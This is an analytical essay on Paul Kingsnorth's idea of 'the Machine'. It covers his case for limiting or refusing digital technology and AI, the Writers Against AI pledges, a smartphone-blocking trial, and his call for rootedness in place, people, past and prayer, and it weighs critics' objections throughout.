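# Paul Kingsnorth on resisting the Machine: refusal, limits and rootedness

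## What Kingsnorth means by the Machine, and why he calls for refusal

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist and essayist who lives on a smallholding in the west of Ireland. Since 2021 he has written mainly about "the Machine", his name for the combined system of technology, state, market and belief in progress that he thinks is replacing human ways of life. He regards artificial intelligence (AI) as its latest product. He wants people to limit or refuse that technology and to live in one place, among people they know, and with prayer.

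Kingsnorth began as an environmental activist. According to the philosopher John Gray (2025) in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, police arrested him at protests against road-building soon after he left Oxford. In the late 1990s he was deputy editor of the green magazine The Ecologist. By 2007 he had tired of the compromises of climate campaigning, according to the theologian Brad East, who reviewed his latest book for Commonweal in January 2026. In 2009 Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine launched the Dark Mountain Project, a circle of writers and artists. In its manifesto, according to *Occasionally Asked Questions*, a page on Kingsnorth's website, they pointed to a cliff edge ahead of humanity and asked why nobody was writing as if it were real. In 2014 he and his wife moved to Ireland with their children because they could not afford a small house with land in England. He joined the Eastern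 Orthodox Church in January 2021, after years of Zen Buddhism and a period in Wicca, and that year started a Substack newsletter, The Abbey of Misrule. He revised its essays into *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity*, which was published in September 2025.

### Three senses of one word

East traces the term "the Machine" to the Welsh poet R. S. Thomas, and Kingsnorth also draws heavily on Lewis Mumford, the American critic of technology who wrote *The Myth of the Machine* in the late 1960s. Kingsnorth's shortest definition is "the human techno-industrial complex". Resurgence's *Rerouting to find meaning*, a review of the book, stresses that he means a "nexus" of political, economic and cultural as well as technological power. The Ecological Citizen's *Opposing the machine* (2026) names global capitalism, the modern nation-state and technoscience among the forces driving it. These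 descriptions present the Machine as a social system, but Kingsnorth also uses the word for a tendency in people and for a spiritual power, and he moves between the three meanings with little warning.

Kingsnorth describes the system most fully in a 2021 newsletter that The American Conservative's *Man Against The Machine* excerpted at length. He lists eleven characteristics, including a large and mostly urban population that depends on the system for survival, a bureaucracy able to monitor citizens, police or military force, a need to expand into new markets, a drive to replace human parts with technological ones, and efficiency as the main measure of value. He also lists ten core values, such as progress, openness, individualism and the belief that "there is no alternative". Another, "technologism", is the view that new technology is benevolent, inevitable and in itself neutral. Most of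 the characteristics would describe ancient Rome fairly well, and Kingsnorth accepts this. In Freddie Sayers's interview with him, *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025), he follows Mumford in treating Egypt under the pharaohs as the first machine society, with slaves as its parts. He says the Enlightenment, the Scientific Revolution and the Industrial Revolution then spread a mechanistic outlook from the West to the rest of the world.

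In one sense, the Machine is a human tendency, the wish to control and to exceed limits. Charles Carman's review of the book in The New Atlantis, *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* (Winter 2026), quotes a passage that calls it "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". In an interview recorded in February 2022 and published by Mere Orthodoxy in 2023, Kingsnorth said that moving to the country is no escape, because "the Machine is in you, you carry it around with you." With Sayers he speaks of a "way of seeing", borrowing from the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who holds that the brain's left hemisphere, good at handling parts, has usurped the right, which grasps wholes. Kingsnorth told Sayers that destroying data centres might be a good idea if they were producing superhuman AI, but that people who still saw the world in the same way would build them again.

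The religious sense has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is a claim about people, that modern societies worship growth and progress while believing themselves secular. Kingsnorth takes from the historian Eugene McCarraher the idea that capitalism is a kind of enchantment, and from Mumford the idea that communities make their greatest efforts only for what they regard as a great religious end. *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism* (Muehlenberg, 2026) quotes passages that describe the creed of this new faith as self-creation through technology, free of dogma and tradition. An atheist could agree with all of the weaker form. The stronger form is a claim about what exists. Kingsnorth told Mere Orthodoxy that technology had become "quite demonic", and added that he meant it literally.

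### Where AI fits

AI is Kingsnorth's main example for the stronger claim. In a 2023 essay for the American online publication The Free Press, he starts from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who saw every technology as extending some human capacity. The wheel extends the legs, for example, and electronic media extend the nervous system. McLuhan expected the last stage to be a simulation of consciousness. Kingsnorth then asks why people would build something they fear. The journalist Ezra Klein had asked AI developers the same question and reported that many felt a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world. Kingsnorth takes "usher" to imply that someone is being brought in, and asks who it is.

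Kingsnorth draws on Rudolf Steiner, the founder of the esoteric movement anthroposophy, who in 1919 foretold the coming of Ahriman, a spirit of matter and cold calculation. In 1986 a computer scientist named David Black argued that computers would serve as Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth says he does not accept Steiner's theology, but he keeps the image. He concludes that the machines are "not just machines" but a body whose mind is still developing, with the internet as its nerves.

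This argument is thin. McLuhan offers an analogy, Klein's developers may have been speaking figuratively, and Black was interpreting a prophet whom Kingsnorth himself rejects. Agreement among such sources is weak evidence that anything is there. Some of the essay's facts are also shaky. Kingsnorth wrote that billions of people were using chatbots daily, a figure far too high for 2023. The rapid progress he expected has largely come, but money, computing power and clever engineering would also explain it. He does not claim to have proved his case, though. He told Sayers in 2025 that he stood by the sentence about the body, that the rest was "an intuition", and that he was not sure humans could create a mind at all.

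Kingsnorth has another religious reading, in which the trouble is pride, and a Christian can accept it without believing that a demon inhabits the internet. The Christian magazine Touchstone reprinted one of his newsletters in its November/December 2026 issue as *Against the Machine*, with the subtitle "On Refusing the Temptation to Make & Be Gods". It opens with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who predicted in 1993 that technology would soon create entities of greater than human intelligence. Vinge saw four routes: computers that become awake, networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. In an essay that ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, summarised in October 2025, Kingsnorth compares the whole project to the Tower of Babel, with silicon in place of brick, and to the serpent's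 promise in Eden that humans would be as gods.

Kingsnorth also makes a secular case for refusing AI, with hardly any mention of theology, in his February 2026 essay *Writers Against AI*. He describes AI as "the latest phase of the long Industrial Revolution", which ruined handloom weavers and blacksmiths first and has now reached the professional classes. He had been reading two essays by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, one on the benefits of AI and one on its dangers. He thinks Amodei struggles in both to explain what people would be for once machines do the research, write the stories and build the houses.

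### From diagnosis to refusal

Kingsnorth argues by story and image and does not set out his case in steps, but it comes down to four.

1. The Machine works by removing limits: on growth, on desire, and on what people may do to nature and to themselves.
2. Neither the left nor the right can reform it, because both share its belief in progress.
3. The problem is spiritual as well as material, so economic, political and technical measures do not reach its cause.
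4. The response must therefore begin with limits that people set on themselves, and with a different way of living.

Kingsnorth's claim about limits does not depend on religious belief. He wrote in 2021 that if the Machine had an ideology, it would be "the breaking of bounds, the destruction of limits". Yet much of what he complains about, such as cameras, QR codes and digital health passes, looks like restriction. He has acknowledged this paradox to his readers. He thinks a Machine society loosens every limit on self-expression while state and business tighten their hold on anyone who gets in the way. This position is coherent, but it makes the premise narrower than it first sounds, because the system removes limits on its own expansion and adds them elsewhere when they help.

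One also doesn't need faith to think that left and right are both part of the problem. In a passage of the book that Gray quotes, Kingsnorth describes the left and corporate capitalism as a pincer, in which the left takes inherited culture apart and corporate capitalism sells the pieces. In the introduction, which Aaron Hughey quotes in *'Against the Machine' should be discussed everywhere* (2025), he dismisses border controls, radical rightist governments and revolutions as treatments for symptoms. This is somewhat persuasive as a description, since few large parties campaign against growth, but it does not show that politics and law cannot impose limits. Kingsnorth himself supplies a small counterexample, which did not require anyone to see the world differently first. Anthropic had used pirated copies of four of his books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by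 writers and publishers. He calls the sum "peanuts" for such a company, but he also counts it as a win for the little guy.

How much religion the argument requires depends on which form of the spiritual premise one accepts. A non-believer can grant that societies pursue what they hold sacred and that a new tax will not change what that is. The claim that a force of evil is at work requires more religious belief. On his website, Kingsnorth says that no answers to the modern crisis will come from economics, politics, science or technology, but neither form of the premise supports so broad a claim. Even a spiritual disease may have symptoms worth treating by ordinary means, just as a temperance preacher can think drunkenness a sin and still vote for licensing laws.

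Kingsnorth calls self-imposed limits on technology "technological ascesis", after the Christian discipline of self-denial, and he compares the pull of a smartphone to the passions that Christian teaching tries to govern. He doesn't own one, partly because he expects he would check his email when he should be looking at his children. The alternative way of living he proposes draws on what he calls the four Ps (past, people, place and prayer) and on "reactionary radicalism", a scholar's term for radical action in defence of an inherited way of life.

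The stronger religious claim makes a practical difference to how far refusal should go. In the Free Press essay, Kingsnorth first recommends choosing one's limits and keeping to them. He then says that if people really are supplying the parts for their own replacement, moderation is "hardly going to be adequate", and he describes those who destroy their phones, leave the internet for good and form communities without it. Readers who do not believe there is a spirit in the network might still choose total refusal for other reasons, but they would have to reject the reason this essay gives for it. Most of the reasons for setting limits would still apply to them.

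Kingsnorth does not offer refusal as a plan for fixing the world. He complained to Mere Orthodoxy that intellectuals are prone to "top-down solutionism", in which they treat the world as a maths puzzle and inevitably arrive at a piece of technology as the answer. He says people have reduced climate change, for example, to the wrong gas entering the air, so they look for a cleaner fuel and leave the economy and its values as they were. He allows that there may be small solutions to some things, but says that "some things are just not solvable." He does not promise that a few thousand people without smartphones will halt AI, so pointing out that they won't does not refute him. He does make some claims about effects, however, and these could turn out false. He told Sayers that human-scale cultures are the best way to create "some form of friction or resistance", and he calls Writers Against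 AI a campaign.

### Carman's objection

Carman finds, in effect, too many definitions of the Machine in the book. Kingsnorth calls it an impulse and a new god, sees it at work in capitalism, cities and Egypt's pyramids, and says Augustine and Thomas Aquinas contributed to it. Carman writes that some of the larger claims are "too vague to call either correct or incorrect", because if ambition and a drive for control are the marks of the Machine, it is hard to say who is free of it. East, who wanted to admire the book, calls the word a catchall for everything Kingsnorth hates about the age. Carman adds that Kingsnorth passes over his disagreements with his own authorities. McGilchrist praises science and systematic thought and opposes abandoning them, while Kingsnorth lists reason among the features of the Machine's gaze and does not fully explain why he approves of being reasonable but not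 of being rational.

The objection seems right about the grand history, largely because Kingsnorth uses "the Machine" in three senses. A surveillance network counts as evidence of the system. People's dislike of it counts as feeling the net tighten, and their enjoyment counts as the tendency within them, or as worship. It is difficult to think of an observation that would count against all three senses at once. The objection is weaker against the system alone, because one can check whether a given society has the eleven characteristics.

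Kingsnorth's definition of the Machine partly undermines his prescriptions. He tells readers to ask whether each device serves humanity or the Machine. Carman notes that Kingsnorth has elsewhere suggested that the Machine age may have begun with writing, and a test that rules out writing rules out nearly everything. Yet Kingsnorth loves books, which he grants are a technology, and he publishes on the internet. His definition cannot explain why these are allowed and a smartphone is not.

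Carman still thinks something is afoot. The review compares Kingsnorth's warning to an Agatha Christie story in which a woman suspects she is being slowly poisoned and the detective arrives a day too late, and it ends by suggesting that people may have to act before they are certain. That is a fair case for precaution, but it doesn't tell people which technologies to avoid. Kingsnorth's working rules are more useful for that than his theory. He avoids sat navs, smart meters and voice assistants, along with anything else "designed either to addict me or to harvest my information." People can use evidence to judge whether a particular product is designed to do either, and can reach a different answer for a paperback than for a phone.

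## Limiting or refusing digital technology and AI

Kingsnorth gives his main practical advice at the end of the 2023 Free Press essay, where he asks how people can live with a digital world they cannot easily leave. His answer is technological ascesis, or self-denial in the use of screens and devices. He reasons that if the digital revolution is a spiritual crisis, it needs a spiritual response, and that Christians have used rules to govern their desires since the beginning.

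### Why he thinks technology is not neutral

Kingsnorth bases the proposal on this premise: "Technology is not neutral. It never was." He rejects the common view that tools are good or bad only according to how people use them. In the Mere Orthodoxy interview, he starts with nuclear weapons and guns, which he says each have one purpose. A smartphone has thousands, so he argues from habit instead. Someone who uses a phone to promote organic farming rather than to look at pornography is still on it all day, and so is everyone who has to use one to get the message. "Nobody has time to go folk dancing", he says, when they are always on their phones. He adds that a phone is a monitoring device, and that governments could not have run vaccine passports without it.

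Part of this is hard to dispute. Companies that earn money from attention design their products to hold it, and using those products for a good purpose does not reduce the time spent on them. Kingsnorth's remark about folk dancing also raises a problem that a purely individual view of tools misses, since dancing needs other people who are free that evening. But his claim that anyone who uses a smartphone is "going to get addicted" and will "undoubtedly" have a rewired brain is too strong. Plenty of people use one mostly for maps and messages.

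The premise that technologies are not neutral is also not enough to justify refusing a particular device. A reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, accepts the premise, because people with imperfect motives make technologies, but still finds Kingsnorth's outlook too dark. Kingsnorth must also judge which way a device pushes its users. In *Can humanity survive the digital age?*, an Audible interview with Kat Johnson, he said that smartphones and AI "make us into their task", and that people should ask what each technology wants from them. Leaving aside the spirits, this means asking what the maker gains when people use a product and which habits the product rewards.

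Not everyone who practises ascesis rejects digital technology. In *The Neon God*, the companion to the Free Press essay, Kingsnorth describes five days as a pilgrim on Mount Athos, the Orthodox monastic republic in Greece. He saw a monk pull a smartphone from his robes and "nearly fell over backwards". Kingsnorth takes this as a sign of how far the digital world has reached. It could also be evidence against him, since a man with long training in self-denial may be able to own a phone without organising his life around it.

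### Drawing lines, or leaving

Kingsnorth describes two degrees of technological ascesis. People who have to live with the web can draw lines, and others can leave it altogether for a community without screens. He compares those who leave to desert hermits and those who draw lines to lay preachers. He does not say exactly when a person should move from drawing lines to leaving, but he suggests possible triggers, such as a vaccine mandate that comes with a digital pass, a state digital currency that nobody can avoid, or a sense of having already been drawn in too deeply.

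Kingsnorth has a "dumb phone" instead of a smartphone, limits his time online and turns the computer off at weekends. He also refuses to scan QR codes, carry a digital health pass or use a state-run digital currency. The first three habits are ascesis in the ordinary sense of restraining an appetite. The refusals are closer to conscientious objection, because they don't restrain a craving. His account of Covid fits this reading, since he told Mere Orthodoxy that his red line was the mandate and not the vaccination. A reader who worries about distraction but not about state control could reasonably adopt only the first three.

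A fixed rule is practical because it requires only one decision. Kingsnorth says it is inconvenient not to have a smartphone, "but I'm just not going to do it", so he no longer has to think about it. He admires the Amish for the same firmness, though he says he is no expert on them. By his account, they ask whether a machine will harm their community and their worship, and if it will, they do without it, however convenient it is. But the Amish make these decisions together, while most of Kingsnorth's readers would have to keep to their rules alone.

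Kingsnorth's friend Mark Boyle, an Irish writer who lives nearby, is much stricter. Boyle spent two years without money and then built a hut in the woods, where he lives without electricity, running water, a phone, a car or the internet. According to Kingsnorth, Boyle will not touch modern technology because he knows that if he started again he would go "right back down the rabbit hole". When Boyle wrote about this life in The Guardian, many readers were angry. They asked what he would do if he needed a hospital, and complained that they paid taxes so that he could live like that.

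Kingsnorth attributes the anger to defensiveness and points out that Boyle wasn't telling anyone else to do the same. This is a fair defence of Boyle, but it works less well for Kingsnorth, who does recommend leaving to some of his readers, because the question about hospitals is legitimate. A few people can live without modern technology near a society that has it, but that doesn't mean everyone could. The interviewer also pointed out that such a life can be lonely where the old community of pubs and firesides has gone. Kingsnorth partly addresses this by advising those who leave to find others who think like them.

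### An AI writing assistant as a test case

Kingsnorth wants people to question every device they use. In the Free Press essay, he says they should ask what it serves: "Humanity or the Machine? Nature or the technium? God or His adversary?" (The technium is the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for technology as a self-organising system.) These questions show how much he thinks is at stake, but they don't help much in deciding whether to use a device, because anyone who could answer them would already have decided. He gave Johnson a more usable question: "Does this improve my life, or make it worse?"

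Ryan Fairchild, a technology lawyer who reviewed the book in Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, prefers two questions that he takes from the social critic Ivan Illich. Does a tool add to my independence, or does it weaken my skills and make me dependent? And does it bring me closer to other people and to God?

To illustrate the difference the two degrees make, suppose that a novelist has an AI writing assistant that flags spelling mistakes, looks up facts and rewrites clumsy sentences. The answers for this example are not rulings by Kingsnorth.

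If she is setting limits, she can judge each function separately. Flagging typos improves the book without weakening any skill she would miss. Rewriting sentences takes over the work she wants to be good at, and the more she uses it, the more she will need it. Looking up facts falls somewhere in between. She might keep the spelling alerts, forbid the rewriting and do her research in a library when she can. Joshua Klein, who edits the American woodworking magazine Mortise & Tenon, has similar rules. In *The Prompt is Not the Craft* he says he is glad of spelling alerts, dislikes automatic correction and will not accept suggestions for better phrasing.

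If she is leaving digital technology altogether, she gives up the laptop and its spelling alerts. Unlike someone who only draws lines around her use, she is considering what she does for the people and systems behind a tool, as well as what it does to her. Kingsnorth argues for leaving because people who use these systems help to build their own replacement. By that argument, it hardly matters how harmless the program is to her, since her subscription pays for the next version and her drafts may help to train it.

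A writer who wants to publish will still find it hard to avoid digital technology completely. Joshua Klein gives the example of Wendell Berry, the American farmer and essayist, who writes by hand. His wife types the drafts on a typewriter they bought in 1956, and the publisher digitises them.

Kingsnorth limits his own use of the internet but refuses AI outright. He told Johnson that he will never use an AI, "at least consciously", and added that he did not know how much longer he would have the choice.

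### Writers Against AI

In February 2026 Kingsnorth turned this refusal into a public campaign. A writer who joins Writers Against AI makes three pledges:

1. not to use AI in their work as a writer;
2. not to support writers who use AI in their work;
3. to support writers, illustrators, editors and others whose work is entirely human-made.

The campaign has no organisation, and Kingsnorth does not intend to run one. "I have no funding and no plan", he wrote. Writers join by agreeing, and they can show it with a logo by Justin Clark, a craftsman in Colorado, which they may print in their books or put on their websites. Clark also made a set of logos for Readers Against AI. On *Against AI*, a page of his website, Kingsnorth offers both sets free to anyone who accepts the three pledges, although the one about writing does not apply to people who only read.

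Nobody keeps a list of members, so the number who have joined is unknown, and the documented uptake is small. Mortise & Tenon built a website for the campaign and now prints the logo in all its publications. A Swedish blogger with an interest in shamanism shared the pledges on 12 February, in *Författare startar internationell kampanj mot AI* (2026). One commenter on the launch essay said they had asked the publisher Search Press for a statement that a book contained no AI work, and that the firm now offers this to all its authors. Another mentioned WarGate Books, which labels its military science fiction "AI Free: Made with Soul". Both practices predate the campaign, as does Mortise & Tenon's ban on generative AI for its authors. Kingsnorth has found some allies, but there is little sign so far that he has changed anyone's mind. Other protests by writers have counted their supporters. In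 March 2026 nearly 10,000 authors put their names to *Don't Steal This Book*, which has no other text, according to The Express Tribune's *Thousands of authors release a blank book* (2026).

The pledge not to support writers who use AI is a boycott, which goes well beyond private abstinence. Kingsnorth says in the Free Press essay that where to draw the line "is a decision that only you can make", but writers who take this pledge also judge where others have drawn theirs, and withhold their "voices" and "money" accordingly. There is a decent case for a boycott, since a writer who does without AI may work more slowly than rivals who use it, and human-made books will need buyers who care about the difference.

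Kingsnorth does not make clear whom the boycott covers. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 33% of novelists surveyed said they used AI in their writing process, mainly for "non-creative" tasks such as searching for information. Read literally, the pledge excludes all of them. Kingsnorth also describes it more narrowly, saying that supporters refuse to back anyone who uses the technology "to replace human creativity", which would presumably not exclude a novelist who had only looked up a date. The literal version would be very hard to keep because, as Joshua Klein points out, AI is now in search engines, email and the software behind his magazine's web store.

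Supporters of a boycott would also have to find out who uses AI. In *Protect Writers*, Afua Hirsch (2026) counts six scandals in eight months over prominent writers accused of using it, and reports that all of the accused were Black or brown. If readers act on suspicion, a boycott may harm some groups of writers more than others, including writers who have done nothing. *Against AI*, an open letter published by Literary Hub, avoids some of this problem by asking American publishers to pledge never to release books made by machines. A publisher can at least ask its authors whether they use AI and write their answers into a contract.

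### Half-measures and inconsistency

Kingsnorth concedes that drawing lines will not be enough if the spiritual diagnosis is right. Fairchild presses this point in Wayfare, arguing that if technology and progress really are the Antichrist, people should fight them "tooth and nail", go further than the machine-breaking Luddites and throw their computers on a bonfire. Yet Kingsnorth in the end asks people only to consider their own limits and to turn to nature, community and God. Fairchild agrees with this modest advice and doesn't want the bonfire, but he thinks the language about the Antichrist implies something much more drastic.

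Christians can answer part of this. The desert monks believed in demons and resisted them with fasting and prayer, so a spiritual enemy does not necessarily call for violence. Kingsnorth likewise told Mere Orthodoxy that resistance is "not necessarily a kind of head-on fight". But this defends only peaceful refusal, and he also defends moderate use. In the same interview he compares technology to the Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which Gandalf dares not even touch, and says, "You can't use it for good. You have to destroy it". Anyone who believed that of the internet would consider even limited use unsafe. It makes more sense to treat the lines he draws as a second best for people who cannot yet leave.

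Kingsnorth publishes a newsletter on Substack and has a YouTube channel, which critics can easily call inconsistent. In the Free Press essay he admits that his way of life is "imperfect, of course—here I am writing on the internet", and says that the purpose was to test what is still possible, never to be pure. He told Mere Orthodoxy that he would like to get the internet out of his house but has no idea how he would then feed his children.

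Kingsnorth does not claim to abstain from digital technology, so using it does not make him a hypocrite. But his justification, that he has to feed his children, would exempt many other people too. An office worker whose employer requires a smartphone or an AI assistant could say the same. Kingsnorth partly accepts this when he says that how far people can go depends on where they come from and how lucky they are. His advice therefore applies most fully to people with the most control over their working lives, and many others may be able to follow it only on evenings and weekends.

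### What happened when people blocked the internet on their phones

Kingsnorth told Mere Orthodoxy that if everybody got rid of their smartphones it would "immensely improve the world, and their life". The claim about their lives is testable. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, ran a randomised trial with 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Participants agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started at once, while the other used their phones as usual for two weeks before starting. This setup happens to be very close to Kingsnorth's own, a dumb phone and a computer at home.

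In the group that started at once, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161. Well-being rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale, while the waiting group's barely changed. Mental health improved somewhat more than well-being, and performance on a computer task that measures sustained attention improved less. When the waiting group took its turn, it improved by similar amounts. Participants spent more time with other people, exercising and outdoors, which seems to explain part of the gain in mood but not the gain in attention.

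These effects are respectable, though some of the ways of presenting them make them look stronger than they are. Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. But on each outcome, about half of the waiting group also improved, with nothing blocked. If the three outcomes varied independently, around 86% of that group would have improved on at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because mood and mental health tend to move together. The researchers also say that the effect on depression was larger than that of antidepressants, while warning that the samples differ. Drug trials usually measure the gain over a placebo, whereas this figure is a before-and-after change in people who knew what the study was about.

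Those expectations could have raised the self-reported scores, though they are less likely to explain the results of the attention task. The volunteers were also unusually willing, with 83% reporting fairly strong motivation to cut down. Only 313 of the 467 completed all three surveys, and they had started with better mental health than those who dropped out.

Even among these willing people, only 266 set up the block, and only 119, about a quarter of the whole group, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Kingsnorth could cite this as evidence of how strong the pull of smartphones is, though inconvenience may explain some of it, since many people never installed the app. Either way, telling people to give up their smartphones will not get most of them to do it. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, suggests in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your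 Smartphone* that employers might offer blocking apps and let their workers vote on adopting them, which is a little closer to how the Amish decide.

The trial supports a modest version of Kingsnorth's claim. Two weeks without mobile internet probably helps people moderately if they already want to cut down. The trial could not show what would happen if everybody gave up their phones together. The benefits might be larger, because friends would be free as well, or people might badly miss the services that now depend on phones.

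The trial also gives more support to setting limits than to refusing technology altogether. Participants kept their computers, and they improved on average even though most did not fully comply. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial that compared the two approaches more directly. For a week, some participants gave up their smartphones and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups did better than people who changed nothing, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The trial lasted only a week and relied on participants' reports of their own phone use, which are often inaccurate. Still, the result counts against recommending total refusal as a way to feel better. Kingsnorth's argument for leaving the internet was never mainly about feeling better, though, and such a trial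 cannot test whether people are helping to build their own replacement.

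## Place, prayer and small communities

People who give up their smartphones still need something to do with the time, preferably with other people. The rest of Kingsnorth's advice is to put down roots, by which he means lasting ties to a place, a community, a past and a God.

### The need for roots

Kingsnorth takes the idea from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote *The Need for Roots* in London in 1943, after the Free French asked her for a plan to renew their country. Weil thought that people have roots through "real, active and natural participation in the life of a community" that keeps alive something of its past and some hopes for its future. Kingsnorth (2021) adds that every lasting culture, however flawed, has had ties to things more durable than its members' wishes. These include human traditions, ancestry and ceremonies, as well as the land and the divine. He calls them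 the four Ps (past, people, place and prayer). He told Sayers that most cultures rest on some combination of the four, and that the modern world replaces them with consumerism, ideology and technology.

Weil's definition depends on taking part, so a newcomer can meet it. Kingsnorth (2023) seems to agree, saying that people belong to the life of a place whether their ancestors lived there or they arrived last month. A stricter test would exclude Kingsnorth himself, an Englishman in Ireland who, according to The European Conservative, joined the Romanian Orthodox Church.

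"Past" and "people" are harder for a newcomer to acquire, and Kingsnorth does not say how long it takes or who decides. Nationalists use the same words, but he rejects their version. He told Sayers that anyone who starts talking about racial purity has "been suckered", and he counts extreme nationalism among the "fake roots" that people grab when they have lost real ones. Because he doesn't say what makes someone a member of "a people", however, others can supply a rule he would hate.

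Drawing on time spent in the west of Ireland and West Papua, Kingsnorth also claims that rooted people are harder to control. His evidence is that the industrial revolution could not have happened without the enclosure of common land and the destruction of the peasantry. This is odd support, because it suggests that rooted people were an obstacle to industrialization but also that they could not stop what happened to them.

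### What the four Ps ask of a person

For Kingsnorth, connection to a place begins with looking after a bit of ground. "It doesn't have to be much", he told Mere Orthodoxy, and before he had a smallholding he grew vegetables on an allotment. He thinks the work teaches people the rhythm of the seasons and makes them care about nature in a way that abstract campaigns don't. He says someone who notices that the birds are disappearing from their neighbourhood will become an environmentalist, but a lecture on climate change won't have that effect. This is plausible for birds but less so for carbon dioxide, which people can't notice while gardening.

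For Kingsnorth, "people" means family first. He and his wife taught their children at home, which he describes as "taking some sovereignty" over their lives. He thinks schools train children for a machine society by teaching as much science and computing as possible, and he wanted his own to spend their days outdoors and learn practical skills. Children taught at home also face less pressure to own a smartphone. But the arrangement meant his wife gave up her work as a doctor, and by early 2022 their teenage daughter had started at a small Steiner school, partly to meet more people.

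Families can get some of the same benefit without land or a parent at home all day. Kingsnorth's interviewer, Tessa Carman, told him about a group of families near her who had agreed to keep their children off smartphones and social media, and who were about to hold a Scottish folk dance. Such a pact also addresses a problem that one family cannot solve alone, because a child without a phone is less likely to feel left out if the neighbours' children don't have one either.

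The past is the vaguest of the four. Kingsnorth warns against choosing a golden age. In *Paul Kingsnorth's Alexandria*, an October 2020 interview in The American Conservative, he says that going back is never possible and that people have to "go through" the breakdown of modern life and recover older values on the other side. He says little about how to do this.

Kingsnorth thinks that religion teaches people to live within limits, and that no culture lasts long without a path to God. He chose Orthodoxy partly because it has barely changed its liturgy, rules or moral teaching in about a thousand years, which makes it the church where he finds the Machine "least present". But he says that everyone else in the church has a smartphone, and that everyone, including him, drives there.

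The Ecological Citizen asks whose culture and whose religion Kingsnorth has in mind, since the book concentrates on Christendom. He has a partial answer in the 2020 interview, where he said that paths to God may differ between cultures and credited his wife's Punjabi family, some of whom practise Sikhism, with showing him what faith can do. The review's other complaint is harder to answer. Medieval Christendom held together partly by excluding Jews and Muslims and subordinating women, yet Kingsnorth has written that premodern women had "more agency and power" than women do now. The review replies that these women could not vote or formally study and had no legal redress for rape within the family. A rooted community can resist outsiders well and still treat some of its members badly, and nothing in the four Ps protects a member who wants to leave.

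### Is the advice too vague?

A November 2025 review in the Catholic magazine Crisis complains that the four Ps "remain largely abstractions". It traces the problem to Kingsnorth's view that the West is already dead. Since he does not want to restore an inherited culture, he has to ask readers to create one, and he cannot tell them what it will contain. The review especially criticizes his closing advice to "raindance on the astroturf". It recommends joining the Christian culture that already exists, with its liturgy and discipline.

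Mere Orthodoxy's *To Be a Christian Is to Sanctify the Machine* defends Kingsnorth on the grounds that practical advice was never the point. It reads the book as the account of an apocalypse and says "He is not giving tips". But Kingsnorth does give concrete tips, and good ones, mostly in interviews, such as growing vegetables, teaching children at home and going to church every week. He has not cut himself off from inherited religion either, since he joined one of the most conservative churches available.

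The charge of vagueness is stronger when it comes to groups. Kingsnorth distrusts blueprints because he thinks ideologies crush the particular places they are supposed to serve. That is a respectable reason for not designing everyone's village, but it leaves readers without answers to questions any village has to settle, such as who owns the land, how members make decisions and what happens when they fall out.

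### The Luddites and the moral economy

Kingsnorth found a name for his politics in a 1982 book by the sociologist Craig Calhoun. Calhoun argued that historians influenced by Marx had been wrong to describe the first opponents of the English factory system as an early working class. These opponents were artisans, farmers, small businessmen and their families. They tried to prevent the system from arriving, whereas factory workers later fought for their rights inside it. Calhoun called the earlier group "reactionary radicals".

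They were defending what Calhoun calls a moral economy, which puts community bonds, local needs and human scale ahead of profit. Kingsnorth gives the example of a weaver's home, where the family lived, worked, trained the children, traded, and grew and ate their food. The factory system separated these activities, so people now work in one place, learn in another and buy what they need in a third.

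The best-known reactionary radicals were the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. According to a passage of Kingsnorth's book quoted in Wayfare, they campaigned for craft control over their trades, a decent livelihood, local autonomy and "the application of improved technology to the common good". They attacked particular machines for interfering with these aims and did not object to machinery as such.

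This gives Kingsnorth a better test than asking whether a device serves God or His adversary. The Luddites asked who controlled a machine and what it did to a trade and a town, which people can find out. But the test would also allow some technology that he refuses. Suppose a group of translators owned an AI system together and used it to shorten their working week without losing income or skill. A Luddite might well have accepted that. Kingsnorth, who says he is happy to call himself a Luddite, has ruled out ever using AI, so on this point he is stricter than they were.

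Kingsnorth admits that the reactionary radicals of England "comprehensively lost". He finds their successors mainly outside the West, among villagers who resist dams and tribal peoples who fight eviction. In rich countries, he says, people will have to rebuild the moral economy, and should start small. He therefore defines reactionary radicalism as an attempt to create, defend or restore a moral economy based on the four Ps. Creating one is very different from defending one. The Luddites already shared trades, neighbours and customs, which presumably made it easier to act together, whereas most people in a modern suburb would have to build those ties first.

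Michael Kirby (2026), reviewing the book for a journal on degrowth (the planned shrinking of rich economies), argues that a return to traditional family and community does not address the material conditions of capitalism. This criticism seems right about Kingsnorth's remedy but less so about his diagnosis. He blames enclosure, factory owners and landlords for destroying the moral economy, which is a material explanation. His remedy, however, relies on people finding land and time for themselves, and he left England because he could not afford land there. A village that wanted to revive local farming might get further by seeking a change in planning law or setting up a community land trust than by relying on residents to change their values.

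Kirby also finds affinities with right-wing thought, and Kingsnorth does share its emphasis on family, tradition and a people. But Kingsnorth accuses conservatives of defending the corporate power that destroyed the communities they say they value, and an economy that put local needs before shareholders would not suit many right-wing parties.

### Barbarians by choice

Kingsnorth's other model comes from Southeast Asia. In an essay for UnHerd, a British online magazine, he says that governments' response to the pandemic convinced him that the state is the chief enemy of human freedom. He thinks people cannot conquer or replace it but can sometimes evade it. He takes his examples from *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), in which the political scientist James C. Scott describes a vast upland region he calls Zomia.

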